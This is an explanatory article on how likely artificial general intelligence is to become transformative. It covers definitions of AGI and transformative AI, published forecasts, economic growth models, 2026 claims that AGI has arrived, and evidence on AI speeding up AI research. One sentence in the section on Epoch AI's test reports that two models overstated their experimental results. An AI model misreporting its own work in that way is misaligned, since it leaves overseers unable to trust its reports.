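# The probability that AGI would be transformative, and why estimates of it differ

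## What the probability means and how definitions change it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters often give separate dates for AGI and TAI. The link between the two dates is the probability that AI becomes transformative given that AGI exists, usually written P(TAI|AGI). Published and implied values range from under 5% to over 90%.

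A forecaster who has a date for AGI and wants one for transformation cannot do without this number. Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI this century at 60%. If AGI would then transform the world before 2100 with probability 90%, the chance of a transformation by that route is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. With a conditional probability of 30% it is 18%, on exactly the same beliefs about when AGI arrives. AI could also transform the world without ever being general, so the full sum has a second term:

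P(TAI) = P(AGI) × P(TAI|AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(TAI|no AGI)

The second term is easy to forget. Hadshar quotes Ajeya Cotra, who wrote one of the best-known forecasts of TAI, as pointing out that machines that only complement human workers could be enough for TAI.

The most common measure of transformation is gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted output of the world economy in a year. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote in his essay *Forecasting transformative AI* that GWP has grown by a few percent a year for more than two centuries. People who forecast transformative AI (TAI) often discuss growth of 15%, 20% or 30% a year. Those rates are easier to picture as doubling times, which equal ln 2 divided by ln(1 + *g*), where *g* is the annual growth rate.

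| Growth a year | Time for output to double | Output after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (roughly today's rate) | 23 years | 1.8 times as large |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 16 times |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 38 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 190 times |

The usual threshold for "explosive growth" is 30% a year. At that rate, the world economy would grow as much in under three years as it now does in a generation.

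### Where the term comes from

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, presented "transformative AI" as Open Philanthropy's term for AI that would bring about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term describes the effect of the AI without specifying what kind of system would cause it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that older terms, such as human-level AI, high-level machine intelligence and AGI, focus concern on systems that are human-like or sufficiently general.

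People soon began to use "transformative" more loosely. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* reports that some use it for change on the scale of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and others only for change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy published a note to clarify how extreme a change it meant, and how much that might differ from what people usually mean by "transformative technologies" or a "fourth industrial revolution". Anyone who uses the word loosely can give a high P(TAI|AGI) without predicting explosive growth, because electricity spread through whole economies and world output still grew by only a few percent a year.

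Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, kept the strong sense. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she describes TAI as software that affects the world as much as the industrial or agricultural revolution did. Her report on "biological anchors", which takes the brain as a guide to how much computation advanced AI might need, uses a slightly different concept. It forecasts the year in which a project could obtain enough computation to train a "transformative model". Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that this means a single model whose many copies, running together, would affect the world at least as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did.

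The change from "has" to "would have" matters a good deal. A model kept in a laboratory because a government forbids its use could satisfy the report's definition without transforming anything. Unlike definitions by effect, definitions by capability such as this one exclude regulation, slow adoption and many other factors from the question.

Karnofsky's later wording is also about capability. It describes AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", and specifically PASTA, AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky gives probabilities for PASTA, then estimates at least a 50% chance that, if it is developed, people as we know them will soon afterwards no longer be the main force in world events. The doubt about whether a capable machine changes the world appears in this second estimate, so a reader who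 looks only at the TAI date will miss it.

### A forecast that left the step out

Forecasts based on computing power are especially prone to skip the link between AGI and transformation. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Matthew Barnett explained the reasoning behind one such forecast. He argued that the supply of useful computation is the most important factor in AI progress, and that AI's ability to automate labour will probably set off a productivity explosion later this century. He dated transformation to when gross world product (GWP) or world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak, or when fewer than one billion biological humans remain alive.

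The model behind the dates, however, estimated when there would be enough computation to train an AGI. A reader objected that it left out a major step, the probability that training an AGI would cause any of the three events. The first AGI might well be very expensive and very uneven, superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, and it might take years or decades to improve enough to raise output or energy use by 30% in a year. The reader thought Barnett had implicitly given this step a probability of 100%.

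Barnett agreed that the post had neglected the matter, but replied that the final distribution of dates had a long tail to allow for high costs, regulation, fine-tuning and safety evaluation. Barnett also doubted that cost would be much of an obstacle. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which at existing hardware prices would cost roughly as much as a human wage. The true requirement could be lower. Much of the economy needs no robots, and for purely intellectual work the better comparison may be the cerebral cortex, which accounts for perhaps a fifth of the total. Evolution may also have left the brain two to ten times larger than its abilities require. Together, the two adjustments would reduce the cost by a factor of 10 to 50.

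Whether this answers the cost objection depends almost entirely on the initial estimate of the brain's computing speed. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, which is between a hundred thousand and a million times Carlsmith's number. They give only a 16% chance that an AGI will cost less than $25 an hour by 2043.

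The long tail is a weaker answer than it looks, because a tail on a distribution of dates can represent delay but not the possibility that AGI arrives and the transformation never follows, unless some of the probability is set aside for "never". It also combines doubt about AGI itself with doubt about its consequences in one curve, so a reader who shares Barnett's view of computation but not his view of regulation cannot change one and keep the other. An explicit P(TAI|AGI) keeps the two doubts separate.

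### What counts as AGI

The loosest definition behind a published estimate comes from a personal forecast with a conditional probability of about 43%. It defines AGI as AI that can do "a significant fraction of cognitive tasks" as well as any human, at no higher cost. It is unclear what fraction counts as significant. A third of office work might qualify, and a world where machines did that much could be richer but otherwise much like the present one.

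OpenAI's charter uses a stricter definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into two requirements, breadth across different kinds of work and enough autonomy to do it without a person directing every action. "Most" is still vague, though it does mean more than half.

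*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), gives a far more exact definition. A commercially available system counts as AGI if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It still qualifies if running it costs up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, and the median expert chose 2050.

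Two features of the LEAP definition lower P(TAI|AGI). An AI can meet the definition even if nursing, building, farming and most of manufacturing stay entirely human. It can also cost five times as much as a person, and at that price an employer has a reason to buy it only where it is much faster or better than a person, or where no person is available. Two other considerations raise the probability. Scientific research is largely non-physical, so a LEAP-style AGI might come close to PASTA, and the cost of running AI models can fall after the first one qualifies.

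Open Philanthropy's 2023 AGI essay contest used a definition that also covers physical work: AI that people can quickly and affordably train to "perform nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". Read literally, this describes a capability, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who entered the contest, take it to mean that the systems must already exist and operate at scale. This is because the organisers were mainly interested in existential risk and, on the entrants' reading, the relevant risk comes from AI doing economically useful work in bulk. They call this "transformative AGI" and distinguish it from AGI that is superhuman but expensive, and from AGI that is cheap but uneven.

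The Forecasting Research Institute used another definition in a 2022 survey that followed its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). In that four-month exercise, superforecasters (people with a proven record in short-range forecasting tournaments) and subject experts tried to persuade one another. According to an account Hadshar co-wrote with the institute, the survey defined AGI as any scenario in which cheap AI systems are "fully substitutable for human labor" or in which AI powers "a comparably profound transformation", economic or otherwise. Under the second condition, AI that caused such a transformation would count as AGI whatever its abilities, even if it didn't replace workers.

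The tournament had also asked forecasters when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Another question was about a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (a conversation in which the judges try hard to expose the machine), answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play. A system could pass all these tests and have little economic effect. P(TAI|AGI) therefore means something quite different when AGI is defined by these tests than when it is defined as cheap substitutes for labour, even though the same forecasters answered questions about both.

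### What counts as transformation

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution gives a sense of scale but doesn't specify a rate of change or a deadline. It also provides little basis for deciding whether the transformation has happened. "A new, qualitatively different future" is even vaguer, and two honest people could disagree for years about whether it had arrived.

Defining TAI by a growth threshold removes this vagueness. In the survey that followed the XPT, TAI meant any scenario in which world output, adjusted for inflation, exceeds 115% of its highest level in any earlier year. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, a rebound from a disaster doesn't count. If output fell by 30% and then grew by 20% the next year, it would be at 84% of its old peak. The forecaster who estimated 43% mostly had a more demanding test in mind, growth above 20% a year for perhaps a couple of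 decades.

A precise threshold can miss transformations it was meant to identify. World output has grown by only a few percent a year since the Industrial Revolution began, so the Industrial Revolution would fail even the 15% test. Growth of 18% a year for 20 years would multiply output by 27 but fail a 20% test. Some transformations might produce little or no growth. AI systems could gain control of governments or armies before they increased production much, or a war fought with AI could destroy most of the economy and determine who controls the rest. Barnett's third criterion, a human population under one billion, covers some of these cases. It also means that a catastrophe caused by AI counts as transformation, whereas under a plain growth test it counts as a failure to transform.

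The Technological Richter Scale, devised by the writer Nate Silver, instead ranks technologies by their broad effect on society. Credit cards are at Level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at Level 8 (the century), agriculture at Level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at Level 10 (the epoch). Karnofsky's original definition groups the agricultural and industrial revolutions together, so Level 9 is the natural threshold for TAI. In LEAP's 2026 survey, experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of reaching exactly Level 8 by 2040 and a 35% chance of reaching Level 9 or 10. Lowering the threshold to Level 8, which would count electricity as transformative, would therefore double the probability from 35% to 70%.

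### How the definitions combine

P(TAI|AGI) belongs to a pair of definitions. Some pairs settle most of the answer before anyone has looked at evidence.

| AGI means AI that can do… | TAI = AI *capable* of effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution | TAI = AI that *has* such effects, at any date | TAI = world output 15% above its earlier peak in some year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A significant fraction of cognitive tasks, at human cost | Open; depends on the fraction | Pushed down | Pushed down furthest |
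| Nearly all non-physical work, at up to 5 times human cost (LEAP) | Fairly high | Open | Pushed down by physical work and cost |
| Nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, already in use at scale | Close to 1 by definition | High | Open; a question for economics |
| All work, cheaply, or else a comparably profound transformation (XPT) | Close to 1 by definition | Close to 1 by definition | Open |

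The bottom row shows how much the definition of TAI can matter even when AGI is as strong as it could be. Under the XPT wording, AGI and an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution are nearly the same event. Defining TAI by economic growth separates them again, because the profound transformation might be slow or might not be economic. The superforecasters in that survey did give the two very different probabilities, with medians for 2070 of 13% for AGI and 3.8% for TAI.

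Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates show how the definition of AGI can change P(TAI|AGI) even when beliefs about the future stay the same. They list ten steps that must all succeed for AGI to transform the world economy by 2043, and multiply the probabilities to get 0.4%. The first two steps, inventing the algorithms (60%) and finding a way for machines to learn faster than people do (40%), have a combined probability of 24%. If completing those two steps counts as AGI, P(TAI|AGI) with a 2043 deadline is 0.4 divided by 24, or a little under 2%. If the system must also cost less than $25 an hour to count, the figure is about 10%. It is 100% under their own definition, which requires all ten steps, including building robots and chip factories and avoiding delays from regulation, wars, pandemics and depressions. A stricter definition of AGI therefore raises P(TAI|AGI) and lowers the probability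 of AGI by 2043, but the probability of transformation by 2043 remains 0.4%.

It is a mistake to multiply one forecaster's P(AGI) by another's P(TAI|AGI) without checking what each meant by AGI. An early date for AGI usually goes with a weak definition, and a high conditional probability usually goes with a strong one. Combining the two implies that transformation is both early and likely, which both forecasters might reject. Combining a P(AGI) based on a strong definition with a P(TAI|AGI) based on a weak one counts the same obstacles twice.

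People do change their estimates once they notice that they are using different definitions of AGI. A critic of the forecaster who gave AGI a 57% chance of *not* being transformative found that figure very hard to believe and thought even 10% would be a stretch. The critic argued that factories could produce intelligent labour in enormous quantities, and that this labour could then improve robots and solar panels. The forecaster answered that the critic seemed to mean something like human minds but better, which was well beyond "a significant fraction of cognitive tasks", and that the probability of transformation should be significantly larger for that kind of AGI. The forecaster's estimate would still not have been 90%, so they also disagreed about what AGI would do.

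### Ever, or within some number of years

A definition of TAI by its effects is incomplete without a deadline. Whether AGI ever transforms the world depends on whether any obstacle is permanent, and few are, because laws change, factories get built and prices fall. But an obstacle that lasts 15 years is enough to prevent a transformation within ten years of AGI's arrival. A forecaster might put the probability that AGI ever transforms the world at 90%, and think a transformation, if it comes, is as likely as not to take longer than 15 years. Their probability of a transformation within 15 years would then be 45%, and either figure could be published as their P(TAI|AGI).

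In the exchange under Barnett's forecast, the critic described an AGI that might need years or decades to improve, and Barnett answered with a long tail of dates. They disagreed about the probability that AGI would be transformative within a given period. Neither claimed that AGI would never matter, and they could have disagreed just as sharply if both had thought it nearly certain to be transformative eventually.

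A time window also needs a starting point, the date of AGI, and at the end of 2026 people still disagreed about whether that date had passed.

### The claim that AGI already exists

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Brockman personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, though users could decide for themselves whether Astra met the definition. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then posted that AGI had arrived. According to Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived'*, the post credited Astra.

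AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition of AGI, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. OpenAI's charter is the obvious candidate for a definition, but Business Standard found no formal claim of AGI in the launch materials. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

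Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, defines AGI by its generality rather than its level of intelligence, and so considers it several years old. Musser (2026) sets out the argument in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were general, even though they were barely articulate, because predicting text requires knowledge of the world and lets a model take on an unlimited range of requests. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared on these grounds in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived. Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel, who championed AGI when the field was out of fashion, do not accept that today's models qualify. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less data. Goertzel, who has used Astra, finds that it works faster than he does but lacks a creative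 spark.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also thinks AGI has yet to arrive, though he expects it soon. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) gives his latest estimate as 2028 or 2029 and lists the abilities he thought AI still lacked that spring: learning continuously from experience, reliable memory, and reasoning without elementary mistakes.

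The test results do not settle whether Astra is AGI, because they bear on different definitions. Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions, and 99.9% when it could retain its own reasoning between moves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called this meaningful progress but said it was not claiming Astra to be AGI. Either score is impressive if AGI is defined by generality. The LEAP definition is about jobs, so the more relevant scores are those Business Standard reports for realistic office tasks (59.3%) and for automating multi-step workflows (41.4%). Neither test samples all occupations, but it is hard to see how a system with those scores could beat a 90th-percentile professional on nine tasks in ten in every non-physical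 job.

Definitions of AGI also differ on whether it must be able to do physical work. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that one of its mathematicians, working with its model Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that there were still no fully self-driving cars and no robots that could match an eight-year-old (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). If AGI means a cheap substitute for all human labour, LeCun's objection shows that it has not arrived, as long as what he said remains true. Under the LEAP definition his objection is irrelevant, because that definition doesn't require driving or handling objects.

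For anyone who thinks that AGI is already here, P(TAI|AGI) is the same as P(TAI), the probability that AI transforms the world. Any deadline counted from the arrival of AGI is also already closer. On the view of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, AGI arrived by 2023, so a ten-year window closes by 2033, and the world economy has grown at an ordinary rate for the first three years of it. That is some evidence against a fast transformation from AGI in their sense, but almost none about a system that could do nearly all human work for less than a human wage, because no such system existed in those years. The two cases therefore need separate probabilities. A forecaster who settled on 90% with cheap substitutes for labour in mind, and who now accepts Brockman's announcement, cannot apply that 90% to Astra.

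## Estimating growth if machines can do all human work

The economic case for a high P(TAI|AGI) is about machines that can do any job a person can do, including physical work. Economists commonly write a country's output as

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

where *Y* is output in a year, *A* is the level of technology, *K* is capital (buildings, equipment, computers) and *L* is labour. The exponent *a* is roughly capital's share of income, about a third. The two exponents add up to 1, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, because there are no extra people to run the extra machines.

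Capital grows when a society invests more than it loses to wear. If it saves a fraction *s* of its output, and a fraction *d* of its capital wears out each year, then

growth of capital = s × (Y/K) − d

Suppose that people save 30% of output and that each year a dollar of capital yields 50 cents of output and 5% of capital wears out. Capital then grows by 0.30 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 10% a year. With a fixed workforce and fixed technology, this rate falls as capital accumulates. Once capital has doubled, each dollar of it yields only 31 cents of output a year, and capital grows by 4.4% a year. After a second doubling, it grows by about 1% a year.

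Now suppose that factories can also produce workers. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes the output of such an economy as Y = A F(K, L + M), where *M* is the stock of machines that do human work and *F* is the rule for combining equipment with labour. Investment can now expand the equipment and the workforce together. If machine workers count as capital, output per dollar of capital stays at 0.5 however much the economy builds, and output grows as fast as capital does:

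growth of output = saving rate × (output/capital) − depreciation

With the same numbers, output grows by 10% a year indefinitely, without any new technology. That is about three times today's rate, but still below even the 15% threshold for TAI. At the same saving rate, growth of 30% requires an output/capital ratio of (0.30 + 0.05)/0.30, or about 1.17. The machine economy would have to produce output equal to the value of its capital in about ten months instead of two years. If the ratio stayed at 0.5, people would have to save 70% of output to reach 30% growth.

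### What a machine worker would cost

Cheap machine workers would raise the ratio, because each dollar of investment would buy more labour. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out how cheap they would have to be. In their model, which also leaves technology fixed, growth exceeds 30% a year if a machine worker costs less than *s*^(10/7) × $150,000. They take Carlsmith's estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and at the hardware prices of the time this gives about $15,000 per worker. A saving rate of 20% is then enough, which is ordinary for a Western country. (They ignore depreciation, so this implies an output/capital ratio of 1.5.)

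The same formula gives very different answers for other costs.

| Cost of a machine worker | Assumption | Saving rate needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 10¹⁵ operations a second | 20% |
| $115,000 | The same, plus a $100,000 robot for every worker | 83% |
| $150,000 | 10¹⁶ operations a second | 100% |
| $1.5 billion | 10²⁰ operations a second, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's lower figure | Impossible |

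Erdil and Besiroglu leave out the cost of robots, though they mention that an industrial robot costs roughly $100,000. Many jobs need no robot, and mass production would lower the price. They also expect the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, which would remove a tenfold cost disadvantage in a little over eight years. A fall from $1.5 billion to $15,000 would take about 40 years at that pace. The estimate of the brain's computing speed therefore matters more here than the choice of growth model.

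Erdil and Besiroglu themselves raise another difficulty. When the human population doubles, twice as many people consume what the economy makes. Machine workers consume nothing that counts as output, so the same number of people must absorb all the extra goods and services. They reply that bringing everyone up to the living standard of the richest residents of their country would multiply output many times over without new technology. They still expect explosive growth to be much harder if AI cannot speed up research.

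### When machines also do the research

Davidson's argument in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, centres on research. World output first grew faster than 0.3% a year around 1400, having passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, and faster than 3% shortly after 1900. On Davidson's account, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. From about 1880, families in the richer countries had fewer children as incomes rose, so extra output no longer produced extra people and growth stopped accelerating. Machines that do human work would restore the feedback loop, since a richer economy can build more of them to produce more ideas.

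Some historical evidence supports this account. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years, and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. The probability of an exact match by chance is 1 in 120. But the largest region, Eurasia, also had better plants and animals to domesticate, and all figures for ancient output are very uncertain.

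The standard equation for the growth of ideas is

growth of A = constant × R^λ ÷ A^β

where *R* is research effort. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is above zero if ideas become harder to find as technology advances. When people do the research, the long-run growth of technology is λ/β times the growth in the number of researchers.

Suppose instead that machines do it, so that *R* rises in proportion to capital. Write output as A × K^b, where *b* is the exponent on everything the economy can manufacture. It equals *a* while people do the production work and 1 when machines do all of it. Capital grows roughly in line with output, so *K* is proportional to A × K^b, and hence to A^(1/(1−b)). Substituting this into the equation for ideas makes the growth of *A* proportional to *A* raised to the power λ/(1−b) − β. If that power is positive,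 each advance makes the next one come faster. Growth therefore keeps accelerating if

λ/β > 1 − b

| What machines do | b | λ/β must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Research only, and extra equipment cannot make up for a lack of workers | 0 | 1 |
| Research only, with production as it is now | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Research and production, with 5% of income going to land and natural resources | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Research and production, with no other scarce input | 1 | 0 |

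The best-known estimate of λ/β, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is about a third for the US economy as a whole. That is easily high enough if machines do all the work, but too low if they do only research.

Trammell and Korinek's review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), also concludes that automating production would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. Automating research alone might not. If λ/β is a third and population grows by 1% a year, it would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from 0.33% to 0.5%. It could still cause a burst of progress. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips had been doubling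 about every ten months. Such a burst might also produce the robots needed to automate everything else.

Some fields have much higher values of λ/β than the economy as a whole. Trammell and Korinek derive a value of about 5 for semiconductors, assuming the industry borrowed nothing from research elsewhere. For AI software, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that efficiency has probably risen faster than research effort, which implies a value above 1. Progress may still be slowed if experiments have to be run one after another, however many researchers there are, or if useful data accumulate only as fast as the economy grows.

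*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer model with two feedback loops. Progress in one research field helps the others, and higher economic output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a "singularity", a date at which output in the model becomes infinite. Real output cannot become infinite, so the result means only that growth becomes very fast before some limit outside the model stops it. Epoch AI's GATE model, from 2025, also includes AI's contribution to its own development. Trammell and Korinek describe its assumptions as partly speculative, and report that it predicts near-complete automation of research within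 several years and rapid growth afterwards. Simulations like these show what follows from their assumptions but don't estimate how likely those assumptions are.

### The physical argument

Carl Shulman, a researcher who reviewed Davidson's report in draft, argues from physical quantities that growth depends on how long a set of machines takes to copy itself, since robots and factories could build more robots and factories. A solar panel generates as much energy in about a year as its manufacture consumed. Living things can copy themselves much faster. According to Davidson, bacteria can double every ten minutes in ideal conditions and phytoplankton every day. Growth of 30% a year requires doubling only every 2.6 years.

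The energy payback time can be used directly in the growth formula. A payback time of one year means an output/capital ratio of 1, measured in energy. If the machine economy put 30% of its energy into making panels and 5% of the panels wore out each year, its energy supply would grow by 25% a year. But making panels also requires factories, and the factories need mines, chemical plants and machine tools, each with its own payback time. Bacteria don't have to build such a supply chain because their raw materials are dissolved around them, and they stop multiplying when these run out.

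Shulman's argument is a good reason to think 30% growth is physically possible, but a weaker reason to think an industrial economy would achieve it. China has had the fastest long-run growth of any large economy so far, at nearly 10% a year for four decades, and it could adopt technology that other countries had already developed.

### The published odds

Sources disagree about the probability Davidson gave for explosive growth by 2100. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (Andersson Lipcsey, 2023) reports 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu report 30% and describe it as conditional on sufficiently advanced AI. Davidson's report contains both numbers, and both are unconditional.

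Davidson's 10% is a lower bound on the probability of explosive growth this century. It comes from a chance above 30% that AI arrives in time and a chance above one in three that growth then becomes explosive. His tentative central estimate, explained in an appendix, is 30%. He gives a 45% chance that a "virtual worker", an AI that can do anything a top human worker could do remotely, will exist by 2080, and about a 60% chance of explosive growth if it does. The product is 27%, and a small allowance for explosive growth without such AI brings the total close to 30%.

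The figure to take from Davidson for P(TAI|AGI) is about 60%, with a third as the lower bound. AGI here means the virtual worker, and TAI means growth above 30% a year for more than ten years, starting before 2100. The 60% is an 80% chance that such machines would tend to cause explosive growth at all, multiplied by a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck intervenes. Davidson based the 80% on his confidence in theories that trace growth to ideas, but lowered it because no economist has seen an economy that runs without human labour. He says he did very little research on bottlenecks. If asked for P(TAI|AGI) directly, he would have said about 75%.

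Even if a bottleneck intervened, Davidson thinks there is an 80% chance that growth would already have passed 5% a year. This adds a 16% probability (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.8) of growth that is very fast by today's standards but never reaches 30%. Some of those cases would meet a 15% threshold.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". Because this estimate requires both events, the probability of explosive growth given widespread automation must be at least about 50%. If they thought widespread automation was 70% likely, for example, that probability would be about 71%. They count growth as explosive if output in a single year is 30% above its earlier peak, which is easier to achieve than Davidson's ten years. They also think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

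Trammell and Korinek give no probabilities, but Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* estimates the probability that each of three feedback loops would be enough by itself to keep AI progress accelerating: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips. These figures cover only AI progress, and the world economy could lag well behind it.

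The estimates overlap too much to count as independent confirmation. Davidson and Korinek are co-authors of the 2026 paper, Erdil and Besiroglu both worked on GATE, and most of the calculations use Bloom's figure for how hard it is to find ideas. Economists gave far lower numbers in a 2018 survey that Davidson discusses. Every expert thought it at least 90% likely that average growth in output per person to 2100 would stay below about 6%. But the survey did not mention AI, and it showed the experts growth data only from 1900 onwards.

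### How much depends on full automation

The simulation by Davidson and colleagues assumes full automation only of software research, but most other calculations that give explosive growth assume that machines can do every kind of work. That is more than most definitions of AGI require. Korinek explicitly assumes that robots will be able to do any physical job soon after AGI arrives. He adds that this will probably take longer than five years, so robots may lag behind AGI if it comes early. Davidson expects a virtual worker to develop the necessary robots quickly, but does not argue for this in the report. A forecaster who uses the LEAP definition of AGI, which covers only non-physical work, therefore also needs to estimate the probability that robots follow within the deadline.

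Some weaker assumptions still give fast growth. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy where machines can build more machines by themselves, but producing consumer goods and services still requires people. The stock of machines can grow very fast while consumption grows more slowly. If the stock grew by 30% a year and capital's exponent in consumption stayed at a third, consumption would grow by 10% a year. Whether such an economy passes a growth test depends on how statisticians weigh the new machines against consumption.

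Erdil and Besiroglu also consider a one-off jump in output. If machines could supply 90% of tasks in almost unlimited quantities, and people concentrated on the other 10%, output could rise a hundredfold, depending on how much the remaining tasks limited production. Growth would average more than 30% a year if this rise happened within 17 years, but less than 10% if it took 50. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the weakest of their arguments, partly because when they wrote, the world's computers could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, which is far from an unlimited supply.

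The assumption about the saving rate is less worrying. People might save less as they became richer, but Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving would not fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating.

### Evidence from 2026 on the research loop

Economic statistics show no sign of the acceleration. The economist William Nordhaus proposed seven tests for an approaching growth explosion and applied them to US data. Five were negative, and the other two pointed to a date around 2100. Trammell and Korinek report that extending the data to 2025 does not change these results. This is fairly good evidence against a gradual acceleration that has already begun, but weaker evidence against one that starts inside AI companies, because that could progress considerably before it affected national output.

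AI is already speeding up research in at least one of these companies. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

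Even a doubling of speed does not show that the loop can sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for cases where AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power, but the world's supply of AI chips was growing rapidly throughout the period METR studied. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) identifies training data and computing power for experiments as inputs that could slow software progress even after AI takes over the researchers' work.

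Epoch AI tested a harder part of the job in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

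The two findings are compatible if AI is now very useful for well-specified research work but still poor at finding new ideas. More copies of the same model may not close that gap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the usual growth model for implying that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher behind OpenAI's early language models. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount it produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. METR's result could reflect progress on either. The simulation that reaches a singularity within six years assumes that AI can already do all of software research, but the models in Epoch AI's test were well short of that.

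## Allowing for tasks and inputs that remain scarce

Even if an AI can draw up the plans, order the parts and get the permits for rewiring a house, an electrician still has to do two days of work. That work is a bottleneck, a task or input that stays scarce and so limits output however cheap everything else becomes. Models of full automation leave no such work for people, but most definitions of AGI allow for it, so a forecaster has to decide how much it would hold the economy back.

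### How a few tasks can limit everything

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how much buyers change the mix of two things when their relative price changes. If one kind of work becomes 10% cheaper and firms use about 5% more of it relative to other work, σ is 0.5, and spending on the cheaper work falls as a share of the total. When σ is 1, the share stays the same, and when σ is above 1, it rises.

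Let *p* be the share of today's economy that consists of tasks AI can do. *X* is the amount of that work, *Z* is the amount of all other work, and both equal 1 today. The constant-elasticity production function is

Y = [p × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−p) × Z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

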